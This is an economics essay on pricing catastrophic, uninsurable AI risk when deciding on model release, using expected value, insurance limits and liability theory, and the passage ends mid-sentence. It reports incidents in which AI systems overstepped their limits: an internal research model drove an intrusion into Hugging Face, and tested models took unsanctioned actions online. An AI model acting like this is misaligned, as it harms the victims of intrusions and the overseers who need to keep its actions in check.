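# How AI developers should price uninsurable catastrophic risk when deciding whether to release a model

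## The release decision and two ways to price its risk

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide whether to release it widely, release it in a limited or staged way, or hold it back. Most of the factors in this release decision are ordinary business ones. The developer weighs revenue against the cost of running the model, and it can insure against or pay for routine problems such as faulty answers and leaked files. A few possible harms are far larger: someone might use the model to make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, or the model might act on a large scale against the wishes of the people running it. The chance of this from any single release may be very small, but the loss could exceed everything the developer owns.

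A risk is uninsurable when insurers will not cover it in full at any premium, because the loss is too large, too correlated (it would strike many policyholders at once) or too hard to estimate. Developers acknowledge that they may face such risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company used the prospectus to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A developer facing such risks still has to decide what to release. Pricing the risk means putting a figure on it that the developer can compare with the gains from release, and different methods produce very different figures.

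### The options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI systems into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Developers give up control as they move toward fully open release.

Wide release can take two forms. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let anyone use it there, which allows the developer to enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and cut users off. Researchers call this structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Or the developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists public benefits of published weights, including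 privacy, competition, local control and the chance to audit the model. But nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, and a skilled attacker can remove the model's safeguards, though these may still deter a casual one.

In a staged release, a developer limits who can use a model, widens access over time, or both. OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with greatly improved cybersecurity skills, only to a consortium of technology companies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it eventually wanted its users to have models of this class, but first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs,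 which it planned to refine on a less risky model. Willison thought giving trusted security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

In Commey's model, selected defenders get the system first. They benefit fully from this head start only if they deploy their protections before the public release and before adversaries obtain an equivalent system elsewhere. Commey treats the waiting times as random, with a constant chance of arrival at every moment. Suppose that defenders need six months on average, that adversaries need about 1.05 years (Commey's baseline) and that the public release follows after six months. The defenders then have about a 52 percent chance of deploying in time. Postponing the public release indefinitely raises this only to 68 percent, because adversaries sometimes obtain an equivalent system first. Delay also leaves everyone outside the selected group without the model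 for longer.

The LessWrong post *staged release* argues that releasing a model in stages would be superfluous for a company that tested well for dangerous capabilities, left a margin for error in those tests and monitored use for abuse. The author's impression was that no company yet did all of this very well.

A developer can also hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described a wider debate inside both companies that autumn. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. Holding a model back gives up its revenue and any benefit to the public, and it does not remove the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills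 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to Commey, OpenAI's own investigation identified the main driver of the intrusion as an internal research model that OpenAI had not released to anyone.

### Probability, expected value and ambiguity

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is. People can estimate the probability of a car accident from long records, but the probability of a disaster that has never happened can only be a degree of belief based on tests, analogies and argument.

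The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the possible outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million, with no loss otherwise, has an expected loss of $10,000. An insurer with many thousands of independent policies like this would pay out close to $10,000 per policy on average, so that figure is a sensible starting point for a premium. The averaging fails when all the policies incur losses at the same time, or when there is only one policy.

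A tail risk is a low-probability outcome at the extreme end of the range of possible losses. Tail risks are hard to assess using expected value because the calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, so a small error in the probability changes the result a lot. If the developer assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is ten times what the developer calculated.

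Decision theorists, when speaking strictly, use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Release decisions involve a lot of ambiguity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. That estimate concerns AI as a whole and is little guide to any one release, but the expected loss at 25 percent is still two and a half times the expected loss at 10 percent. More testing can remove only some of the uncertainty. Some researchers want developers to base deployment on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such arguments cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable,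 high-impact failures.

### The private price and the social price

Two people who agree on the probability of a risk can still price it very differently if they count different losses. The private price of a risk is the developer's own expected loss. The social price is the total expected loss to everyone, including the developer.

Commey gives the distinction a compact form. A private laboratory picks the release policy that maximises

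U = π − χJ

where π is its profit under that policy, J is the total harm that follows (with later harm discounted) and χ is the share of the harm that falls on the laboratory. If χ is 1, the laboratory feels all the harm it causes. If χ is 0.01, it will accept a hundred dollars of harm to others and itself for a little over one dollar of profit. A social planner, the imaginary official whom economists use to stand for everyone's interests, subtracts the whole harm. The planner also counts benefits that never reach the laboratory's accounts.

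Because developers leave those benefits out of their own calculations, they do not always lean towards release. Commey points out that a company that earns its money by controlling access may restrict a model more than society would want, since it keeps the revenue while others lose the protections that defenders would have built with the model. The opposite error arises when open release helps a company set a technical standard or undercut a competitor while other people suffer from the misuse. The second error is more worrying for catastrophic harm, because almost all of that harm can fall on people other than the developer.

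Commey's model takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input, so anyone who uses it must first decide what that cost is and how to count it. This is hard when the possible loss has no obvious limit.

### What "unbounded" can mean

People who call a possible loss unbounded may only mean that it is larger than any firm's assets. That bar is higher now that AI developers are very rich. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and the sale raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Victims of a disaster could not count on all of this money, because suppliers would also have large claims on it. Tully found that Anthropic had $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70 percent of which it cannot cancel.

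A loss may also exceed all the insurance available. Insurers buy their own cover from reinsurers, who spread the largest losses around the world. The broker Aon estimated that reinsurers' capital had reached a record $800 billion by mid-2026, as reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). That money has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else that reinsurers insure, and they could not spend it all on one event and stay in business. S&P Global Ratings judged in *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* that the sector could probably withstand industry-wide losses of more than $300 billion and still have strong capital. In the passage of its prospectus that Nolan quotes, Anthropic says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

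In the strictest sense, an unbounded loss has no finite maximum. Human extinction is the usual candidate, since it would destroy every future life along with the present ones, and people dispute whether any finite sum can represent that loss. A loss of ten trillion dollars would ruin any developer and overwhelm any insurer, but one can still multiply it by a probability to calculate an expected loss. If the loss has no maximum, its expected value may not be finite.

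### A worked example

The methods for pricing a catastrophic risk are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a developer has a finished model and must choose among the three options. The numbers, in billions of dollars, are invented and are not estimates for any real system.

| Option | Society's gain | Society's loss if the model proves catastrophic | Developer's earnings | Most the developer can lose |
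|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 60 | 10,000 | 12 | 150 |
| Staged release | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society here means everyone, including the developer. The gains arrive whether or not there is a catastrophe, and a catastrophe subtracts the loss from them. The probability that the model is catastrophic depends only on the model, so it is the same in every row, and the developer's choice changes only how much damage follows. Staged release does far less damage because the developer can watch a small group of users and withdraw access before the harm spreads. That assumption is optimistic, and so is the row of zeros for holding back, given what OpenAI's internal model did in July 2026.

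The developer can lose at most its assets of 150, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. That is the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's cash before the share sale. The figure would be higher if it included shareholders' losses, since Tully put Anthropic's anticipated market value at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion and a catastrophe could wipe out most of that. Even the higher figure is only a fifth of the damage in the example.

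Now suppose the probability that the model proves catastrophic is 1 in 10,000. For society the expected loss from wide release is

1/10,000 × $10,000 billion = $1 billion.

For the developer it is

1/10,000 × $150 billion = $15 million.

The social price is about 67 times the private price. The developer would bear 1.5 percent of the harm from wide release (χ = 0.015 in Commey's notation) but collect 20 percent of the gain. A $15 million charge is only about an eighth of one percent of $12 billion in earnings, too little to notice in a sales forecast.

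A company that answered only for its shareholders' money would use the $15 million figure, but some developers have broader duties. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. This duty gives its directors a reason to consider the $1 billion figure as well, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

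Both numbers are also odd because nobody in this example will actually lose $1 billion or $15 million. Either the model is safe and nothing is lost, or it is catastrophic and the world loses ten thousand times the social price, with no later good luck to make up for it. Which of the two figures should guide the developer, and is an expected loss the right basis for this decision at all?

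## Why insurance and liability leave the price too low

In the worked example, wide release has an expected cost of $15 million to the developer and $1 billion to society. An insurer or a court could in principle close that gap. An insurer that covered the whole loss would have to charge at least $1 billion for the policy, and a developer that expected to compensate every victim would budget a similar sum. Premiums and lawsuits do much to make firms careful about ordinary accidents, but insurers will not sell enough cover for catastrophes, and courts cannot collect more than the developer owns.

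### What makes a risk insurable

A risk is easy to insure when losses strike policyholders independently, insurers can estimate the probability of a loss, the largest possible loss is limited, and customers can afford the premium. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out a more detailed list of nine criteria. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied all nine to generative AI in October 2025. Generative AI failed three outright, had serious difficulty with five and clearly passed one, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). The assessment included everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot's false answers, and catastrophic harm meets the criteria less well than these do.

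Independent claims make an insurer's total payout predictable. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay out $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will usually fall within about $10 million of that, and a $130 million reserve will cover almost any year. If a single event triggers every claim, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one.

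AI losses look more like the second case, because thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Allen quotes, said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or a long power failure would spread further, producing claims on life, property and business policies even from policyholders who had never used AI. It would also cut the value of the investments from which insurers pay claims.

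Insurers also have little basis for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Even ordinary AI claims show no stable pattern. Allen lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. There are no catastrophe claims to study. Testers can count warning signs. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. But none of that summer's incidents did substantial harm, so an actuary would still have to guess how often such an action leads to disaster.

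The risk is even harder to insure because the developer knows more about its model than the insurer does. A developer with an unusually dangerous model has the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection), and once covered it has less reason to be careful (moral hazard). Staged release can widen this knowledge gap. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't evaluate the newest models because access was restricted, and so had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

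An insurer can't pay more than it has, so the loss it covers must be limited. The $10 trillion loss in the example is more than twelve times the $800 billion of capital that the world's reinsurers held in mid-2026. An insurer can protect itself by capping what the policy pays, but the victims then bear the rest of the loss.

The premium condition is hard to meet because an insurer must charge for more than the expected loss. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is $1 billion, which a developer earning $12 billion from the release could pay. But the insurer must also hold capital against the loss, and its investors want a return on that capital. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and law, points out that highly volatile losses force insurers to hold larger buffers. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year, an insurer that set aside the full $10,000 billion for one year would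 need to charge $500 billion on top of the expected loss, while society's entire gain from wide release is $60 billion. Even a policy limited to the developer's own $150 billion of assets would carry a capital charge of $7.5 billion, 500 times the expected loss on that policy. A real insurer could lower the charge by backing several unrelated risks with the same capital, but the saving shrinks as the single loss grows relative to everything else the insurer covers.

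### The market in 2026

Insurers spent 2026 preparing to leave AI out of their standard policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three exclusions for generative AI that the Insurance Services Office (ISO) made available in January. Most American insurers build on ISO wording. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. A narrower one removes only the personal and advertising injury. The third applies to cover for a company's products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage, which would make up most of the harm in a catastrophe.

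More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to Allen. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void a defendant's cover by mentioning AI in the complaint. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file for. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Jergler that she expected many insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but that nobody yet knew how broad they would be.

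Exclusions of this kind mainly affect businesses that use AI. The companies that build the models have trouble buying cover on any terms. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Allen quotes Kalinich as saying that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers. In July 2026, a group of insurers, brokers and researchers, some of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched a larger arrangement with about $500 million of private cover and, above that, a fund in the low tens of billions that the AI industry would pay for. A $30 billion fund would cover only 0.3 percent of the loss in the example.

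OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can pass some risk on to reinsurers, but the developer's own money still covers the rest, so keeping that risk in a captive adds nothing to the funds available to pay victims. Contracts can also move losses away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. The customer bears any remaining loss or passes it on. These terms do not bind a third party injured by the model, but that person may find it easier to sue the business that used the model than the developer.

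Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). According to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), even the whole insurance industry may lack the expertise and capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

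The prospectus's statement about capacity compares the size of a loss with the size of the insurance industry, so it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. The figures for reinsurers' capital support it. The prospectus is weak evidence of that likelihood, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, and the word "may" commits Anthropic to very little.

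More data will help insurers price defamation, faulty advice and most of the other claims that AI now produces, but it will not give them the capital to pay for a loss of trillions of dollars. Private insurers agreed to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments took on the largest losses. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that concerns about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They observed that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expected a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about most of today's claims. Allen replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and that a fault in a widely used model could spread much further across unrelated firms than a typical data breach does.

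### The judgment-proof problem

Low demand also contributes to the shortage of cover. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy full insurance. In his example, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person can lose only $30,000, so 70% of the premium for a full policy would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral party in this position (one who cares only about expected money) buys no insurance, even at a fair price. A risk-averse party buys none if its assets are below a certain level.

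In the release example, 98.5 percent of the fair premium for full cover would go to protect other people. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore turn the policy down, even if an insurer had the capital to offer it.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award. The term sometimes applies only to people with no assets at all, but Shavell uses it for anyone who cannot pay in full, and in that sense a very rich company can be judgment-proof too. His model has four quantities. The firm takes care that costs it x. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the last. An accident does harm h, and the firm has assets y. The best level of care for society minimises

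x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Society should keep spending on care until the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, a risk-neutral firm minimises

x + p(x) × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. When the harm exceeds the assets, h drops out of the firm's calculation. The firm then takes the same care whether the accident would cost twice its assets or a thousand times as much.

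Suppose a developer can spend money on making its model safer before deciding whether to release it. The probability of catastrophe from wide release is inversely proportional to this spending, and is 1 in 10,000 if the developer spends $1 billion. With a possible harm of $10,000 billion, the best amount for society is $1 billion. A developer that can lose only $150 billion does best for itself by spending about $122 million, which leaves the probability at about 1 in 1,225. It saves $878 million on safety but raises society's expected loss from $1 billion to nearly $8.2 billion. If the possible harm doubled, the best amount for society would rise to about $1.4 billion, but the developer would still spend $122 million.

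Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. A firm that meets the standard escapes liability, so it has a stronger reason to comply. If the law required the full $1 billion of safety work, the developer would still break the rule, because falling short would cost it only about $245 million, half in safety spending and half in expected damages. It would comply only if its assets exceeded $2,500 billion, a quarter of the possible harm. A negligence rule also needs a settled standard of reasonable care, and none exists yet for AI, according to a study of British law by the Ada Lovelace Institute that Allen cites. And a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it may still go ahead with an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile.

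### Where the developer and society part ways

Shavell extends the model to the choice of whether to undertake a risky activity at all. He suggests that an electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it can lose only the $100 million. A risk-neutral firm that gains b from an activity goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y, when it should do so only if b exceeds x + p(x)h.

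A release decision has the same form, except that the developer is comparing two ways of going ahead. Take the safety spending as already made and let p be the probability that the model is catastrophic. Under strict liability the developer does better from wide release than from staged release when

12 − 150p > 10 − 40p,

or whenever p is below 1 in 55. Society does better from wide release when

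60 − 10,000p > 50 − 40p,

which requires p to be below 1 in 996. If a catastrophe also cancelled the gains from the release, the two thresholds would be 1 in 56 and 1 in 997. The expected results at four probabilities, in billions of dollars, are:

| Probability of catastrophe | Society, wide release | Society, staged release | Developer, wide release | Developer, staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
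| 1 in 10,000 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 500 | 40.0 | 49.9 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100 | −40.0 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 20 | −440.0 | 48.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The developer and society both prefer wide release at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and staged release at 1 in 20, so the low private price does not change the decision in either case. They disagree when the risk is between the two thresholds. At 1 in 100, the developer still chooses wide release, even though it is worse for society than never releasing the model. That choice gains the developer $0.9 billion and costs society almost $90 billion.

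A worse catastrophe widens this range. If the possible harm from wide release were ten times larger, society would accept wide release only at probabilities below 1 in 9,996, but the developer's threshold would stay at 1 in 55.

Making the developer pay for all the harm would not align its choice exactly with society's interest either. If a court could somehow collect the full $10,000 billion, the developer would choose wide release only if the risk were below 1 in 4,980. That is more cautious than is best for society, because the developer collects only $2 billion of the extra $10 billion that wide release brings.

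### When nobody is left to sue

Liability is weakest against the worst outcomes. The damages a court could collect rise with the harm only until they equal the developer's assets. If the harm is so great that no court or claimant survives, nothing can be collected. The developer's owners would lose their property and their lives in such a disaster, which gives them a reason to be careful, but liability would not strengthen that reason.

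If half of all catastrophes would leave no working courts, the damages the developer expects to pay in the example also fall, from $15 million to $7.5 million. An insurance policy is likewise worthless if nobody is left to pay the claim or receive the money.

Reforms that act only after the disaster, such as larger awards, longer prison sentences or bigger compensation funds, come too late to help here. The developer has to bear the cost earlier, for instance through a charge before release or punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

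### Whether developers have enough to lose

Shavell's model includes only money that a court can take, but developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe. For example, the owners stand to lose the company's whole market value. Suppose the developer counts $2,000 billion as its possible loss from wide release, near the top of the range analysts expected for Anthropic. Its threshold then moves from 1 in 55 to 1 in 980, almost the same as society's. This is a serious objection because, on these numbers, it nearly removes the problem.

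The two thresholds match closely partly by luck. In the example, the developer collects a fifth of the extra gain from wide release, and its $2,000 billion market value happens to be a fifth of the harm. If the harm were ten times larger, the developer's threshold would hardly change, while society's would fall to 1 in 9,996. A developer that counts the possible loss of its market value should also count possible increases in it. If choosing wide over staged release raised that value by 1 percent, the owners would gain another $20 billion and the developer's threshold would rise back to about 1 in 89.

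Reputation also deters some harms better than others. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure backs up the law well when a product injures its buyers, because they can stop buying it, but does much less for catastrophic accidents that don't arise through the use of a product. Trout, who works for an insurer of AI systems, expects that an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused the accident would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent such an accident.

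A company's wish to survive can even push it toward release. Trout describes AI developers as in an existential race for market share, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position. Suppose a developer believes that a staged release gives it a 5 percent chance of losing its $150 billion to a faster rival. That adds $7.5 billion to the expected cost of staging, so the developer now prefers wide release whenever the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 12. If the company also expects the government to rescue it, it expects to lose less in a catastrophe.

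Another objection is that the developer's decision-makers and other staff, along with their families, would die in an extinction like everyone else. Some of them take this seriously. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the chance of extinction from AI above 10 percent.

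Employees' fear for their own lives, however, covers only a tiny part of the social price. A purely self-interested employee who values their life at $10 million would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for anything over $1,000. Many employees of a leading AI company own shares that could rise by far more than that after a successful release. If 5,000 of them each valued their lives at $10 million, the total would be $50 billion, or 0.5% of the harm in the example. Including it would move the developer's threshold only from 1 in 55 to 1 in 80. When the most worried employees resign, those left to make the decision are less worried on average. Trout also expects founders in a young industry to be overconfident, and sharing the danger will not deter someone who underestimates its probability.

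Employees may care about other people's lives as well as their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety. If he is right, the company may behave better than its private price would suggest, but it would be acting out of conscience, since neither courts nor insurers require it.

### Product liability or an approval process

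These questions became a public dispute in September 2026. Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss how to do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the companies they could slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

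In an interview with Bloomberg, Sacks agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He was also open to transparency rules and independent audits. But he thought the danger was overstated, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic".

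There is a good case for relying on liability. Courts judge harm that has already happened, so they don't need to predict which models are dangerous, and victims can sue without waiting for a regulator. Sacks also feared that an approval process would replace liability, and some proposals do weaken it. Allen describes an Ohio bill under which a developer that passed a licensed auditor's check would be legally presumed not liable for the harms the check covered.

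A writer at Talking Points Memo, who dislikes Sacks, agrees that liability is a central issue and blames much of Big Tech's history on harm to outsiders that nobody properly accounted for. The stronger reply to Sacks comes from Shavell's model. Liability works as Sacks says for harms that a developer can pay for, which covers nearly every lawsuit AI companies have faced so far. In the example, it stops working at $150 billion, and most of the expected harm from wide release lies above that figure. If Sacks is right that catastrophe is very unlikely, this limit may not matter, since at 1 in 10,000 the developer and society would choose the same option. The dispute is therefore largely about the probability, and liability gives the developer little reason to find out whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, because the developer would choose wide release either way.

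Stricter liability cannot make a developer pay more than it owns. Constantin reports that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that a developer was careless. That should help people with ordinary claims. But Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant owes more than it can pay, is more severe under strict liability than under negligence.

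Khan raised criminal cases, and Shavell notes that the threat of prison may deter people who have too little money for damages to deter them, although punishment is costly for society. Shavell also sees a use for direct safety regulation, because a firm must comply before it may act, however little money it has. But regulators can require only the precautions they know about, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. An approval process could therefore work alongside product liability and address the harms no developer could pay for. Sacks's objection to a process that "supersedes" liability would not apply if victims could still sue.

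## Expected value: charging the release for the whole expected harm

Even if no court or insurer will charge a developer for the full harm, the developer can charge itself. It can enter the social price of each option in its own accounts and choose the option with the best average result for everyone. For wide release at a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would enter $1 billion instead of $15 million.

### The procedure

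The developer first lists what could happen under each option, including the likely outcome in which nothing goes wrong. It gives each outcome a probability, with the probabilities for each option adding up to 1. It then values the gains and losses to everyone in each outcome. Finally, it calculates the expected value of each option and picks the option with the highest.

Most of the work lies in finding the probabilities and losses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split misuse into separate kinds of attack. For each kind, the expected harm in a year is

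N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. If an attack has several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and sometimes higher than 1 for open weights, because users can strip out the safeguards.

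Their factors are illustrative guesses. They found too little evidence to put a number on biological attacks, and they want the method to inform the thresholds at which developers add safeguards, not to settle release decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is more sceptical. It describes cost-benefit analysis as largely untested for frontier AI and poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify. But a developer that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still calculate how high that probability would have to be to change the decision.

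### Where the best option changes

In the worked example, wide release is best for society below a risk of 1 in 996, and staged release is best above it. Above 1 in 167, wide release is worse than holding the model back. The developer therefore needs to know whether the risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000, but it doesn't need to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000, since it would choose wide release in both cases.

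Holding back is never the best option in the example, because staged release gains $50 billion and loses only $40 billion even if a catastrophe is certain. This odd result depends on the optimistic assumption that the developer can withdraw access before much harm spreads. If a catastrophe under staged release cost $1,000 billion, holding back would be best at any probability above 1 in 20. The probability above which staged release beats wide release would rise only slightly, from 1 in 996 to 1 in 900.

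### Counting losses the developer will never pay

A firm that injures someone owes compensation, and few people think it owes less because it can't afford to pay. A driver with no savings or insurance has no better excuse for speeding than a rich driver. Bankruptcy limits what the victims can collect, but their injuries are just as bad. A developer that would count a $1 million harm in full therefore has no good reason to count only 1.5 percent of a $10 trillion harm.

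The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people outside the company. He thinks the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A developer that used the social price would voluntarily correct some of this inefficiency, but it would be too cautious unless it counted other people's gains as well as their losses.

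One objection is that directors manage other people's money and have no right to give it up to protect strangers. At a risk of 1 in 100, choosing staged over wide release costs the developer's shareholders $0.9 billion in expected earnings. But American courts usually give directors wide discretion over business decisions, and a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must consider other people's interests. Many shareholders would also be better off with staged release. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 percent of the developer and bears 0.1 percent of the gains and losses to everyone else. Wide release at a risk of 1 in 100 would earn the fund an extra $9 million from its stake and cost it about $90 million elsewhere. The objection is stronger for founders and employees whose wealth is mostly in the company, and for a developer that expects a less careful rival to take its customers.

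Another objection is that nobody elected an AI company to decide which risks the world should run. The expected-value procedure does not remove this problem, since at a risk of 1 in 10,000 it favours wide release because the average result is good, even though the developer has not asked the people it endangers and could not compensate them. But a developer that uses the private price imposes the same danger and gives those people even less weight. The lack of a mandate is a poor reason to ignore the public's losses, though it is a reason to seek public approval before a dangerous release.

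The developer can also reduce its own discretion by using the values that governments use. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject, as a guide for democratic governments, the argument that the present generation should accept extreme costs to lower the risk of existential catastrophe.

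### Putting a price on deaths

US agencies convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. That figure is the total they would pay for small reductions in risk, not a price any of them put on their own certain death.

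The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates annually, gives the current value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

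Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,

and the social price of those deaths is

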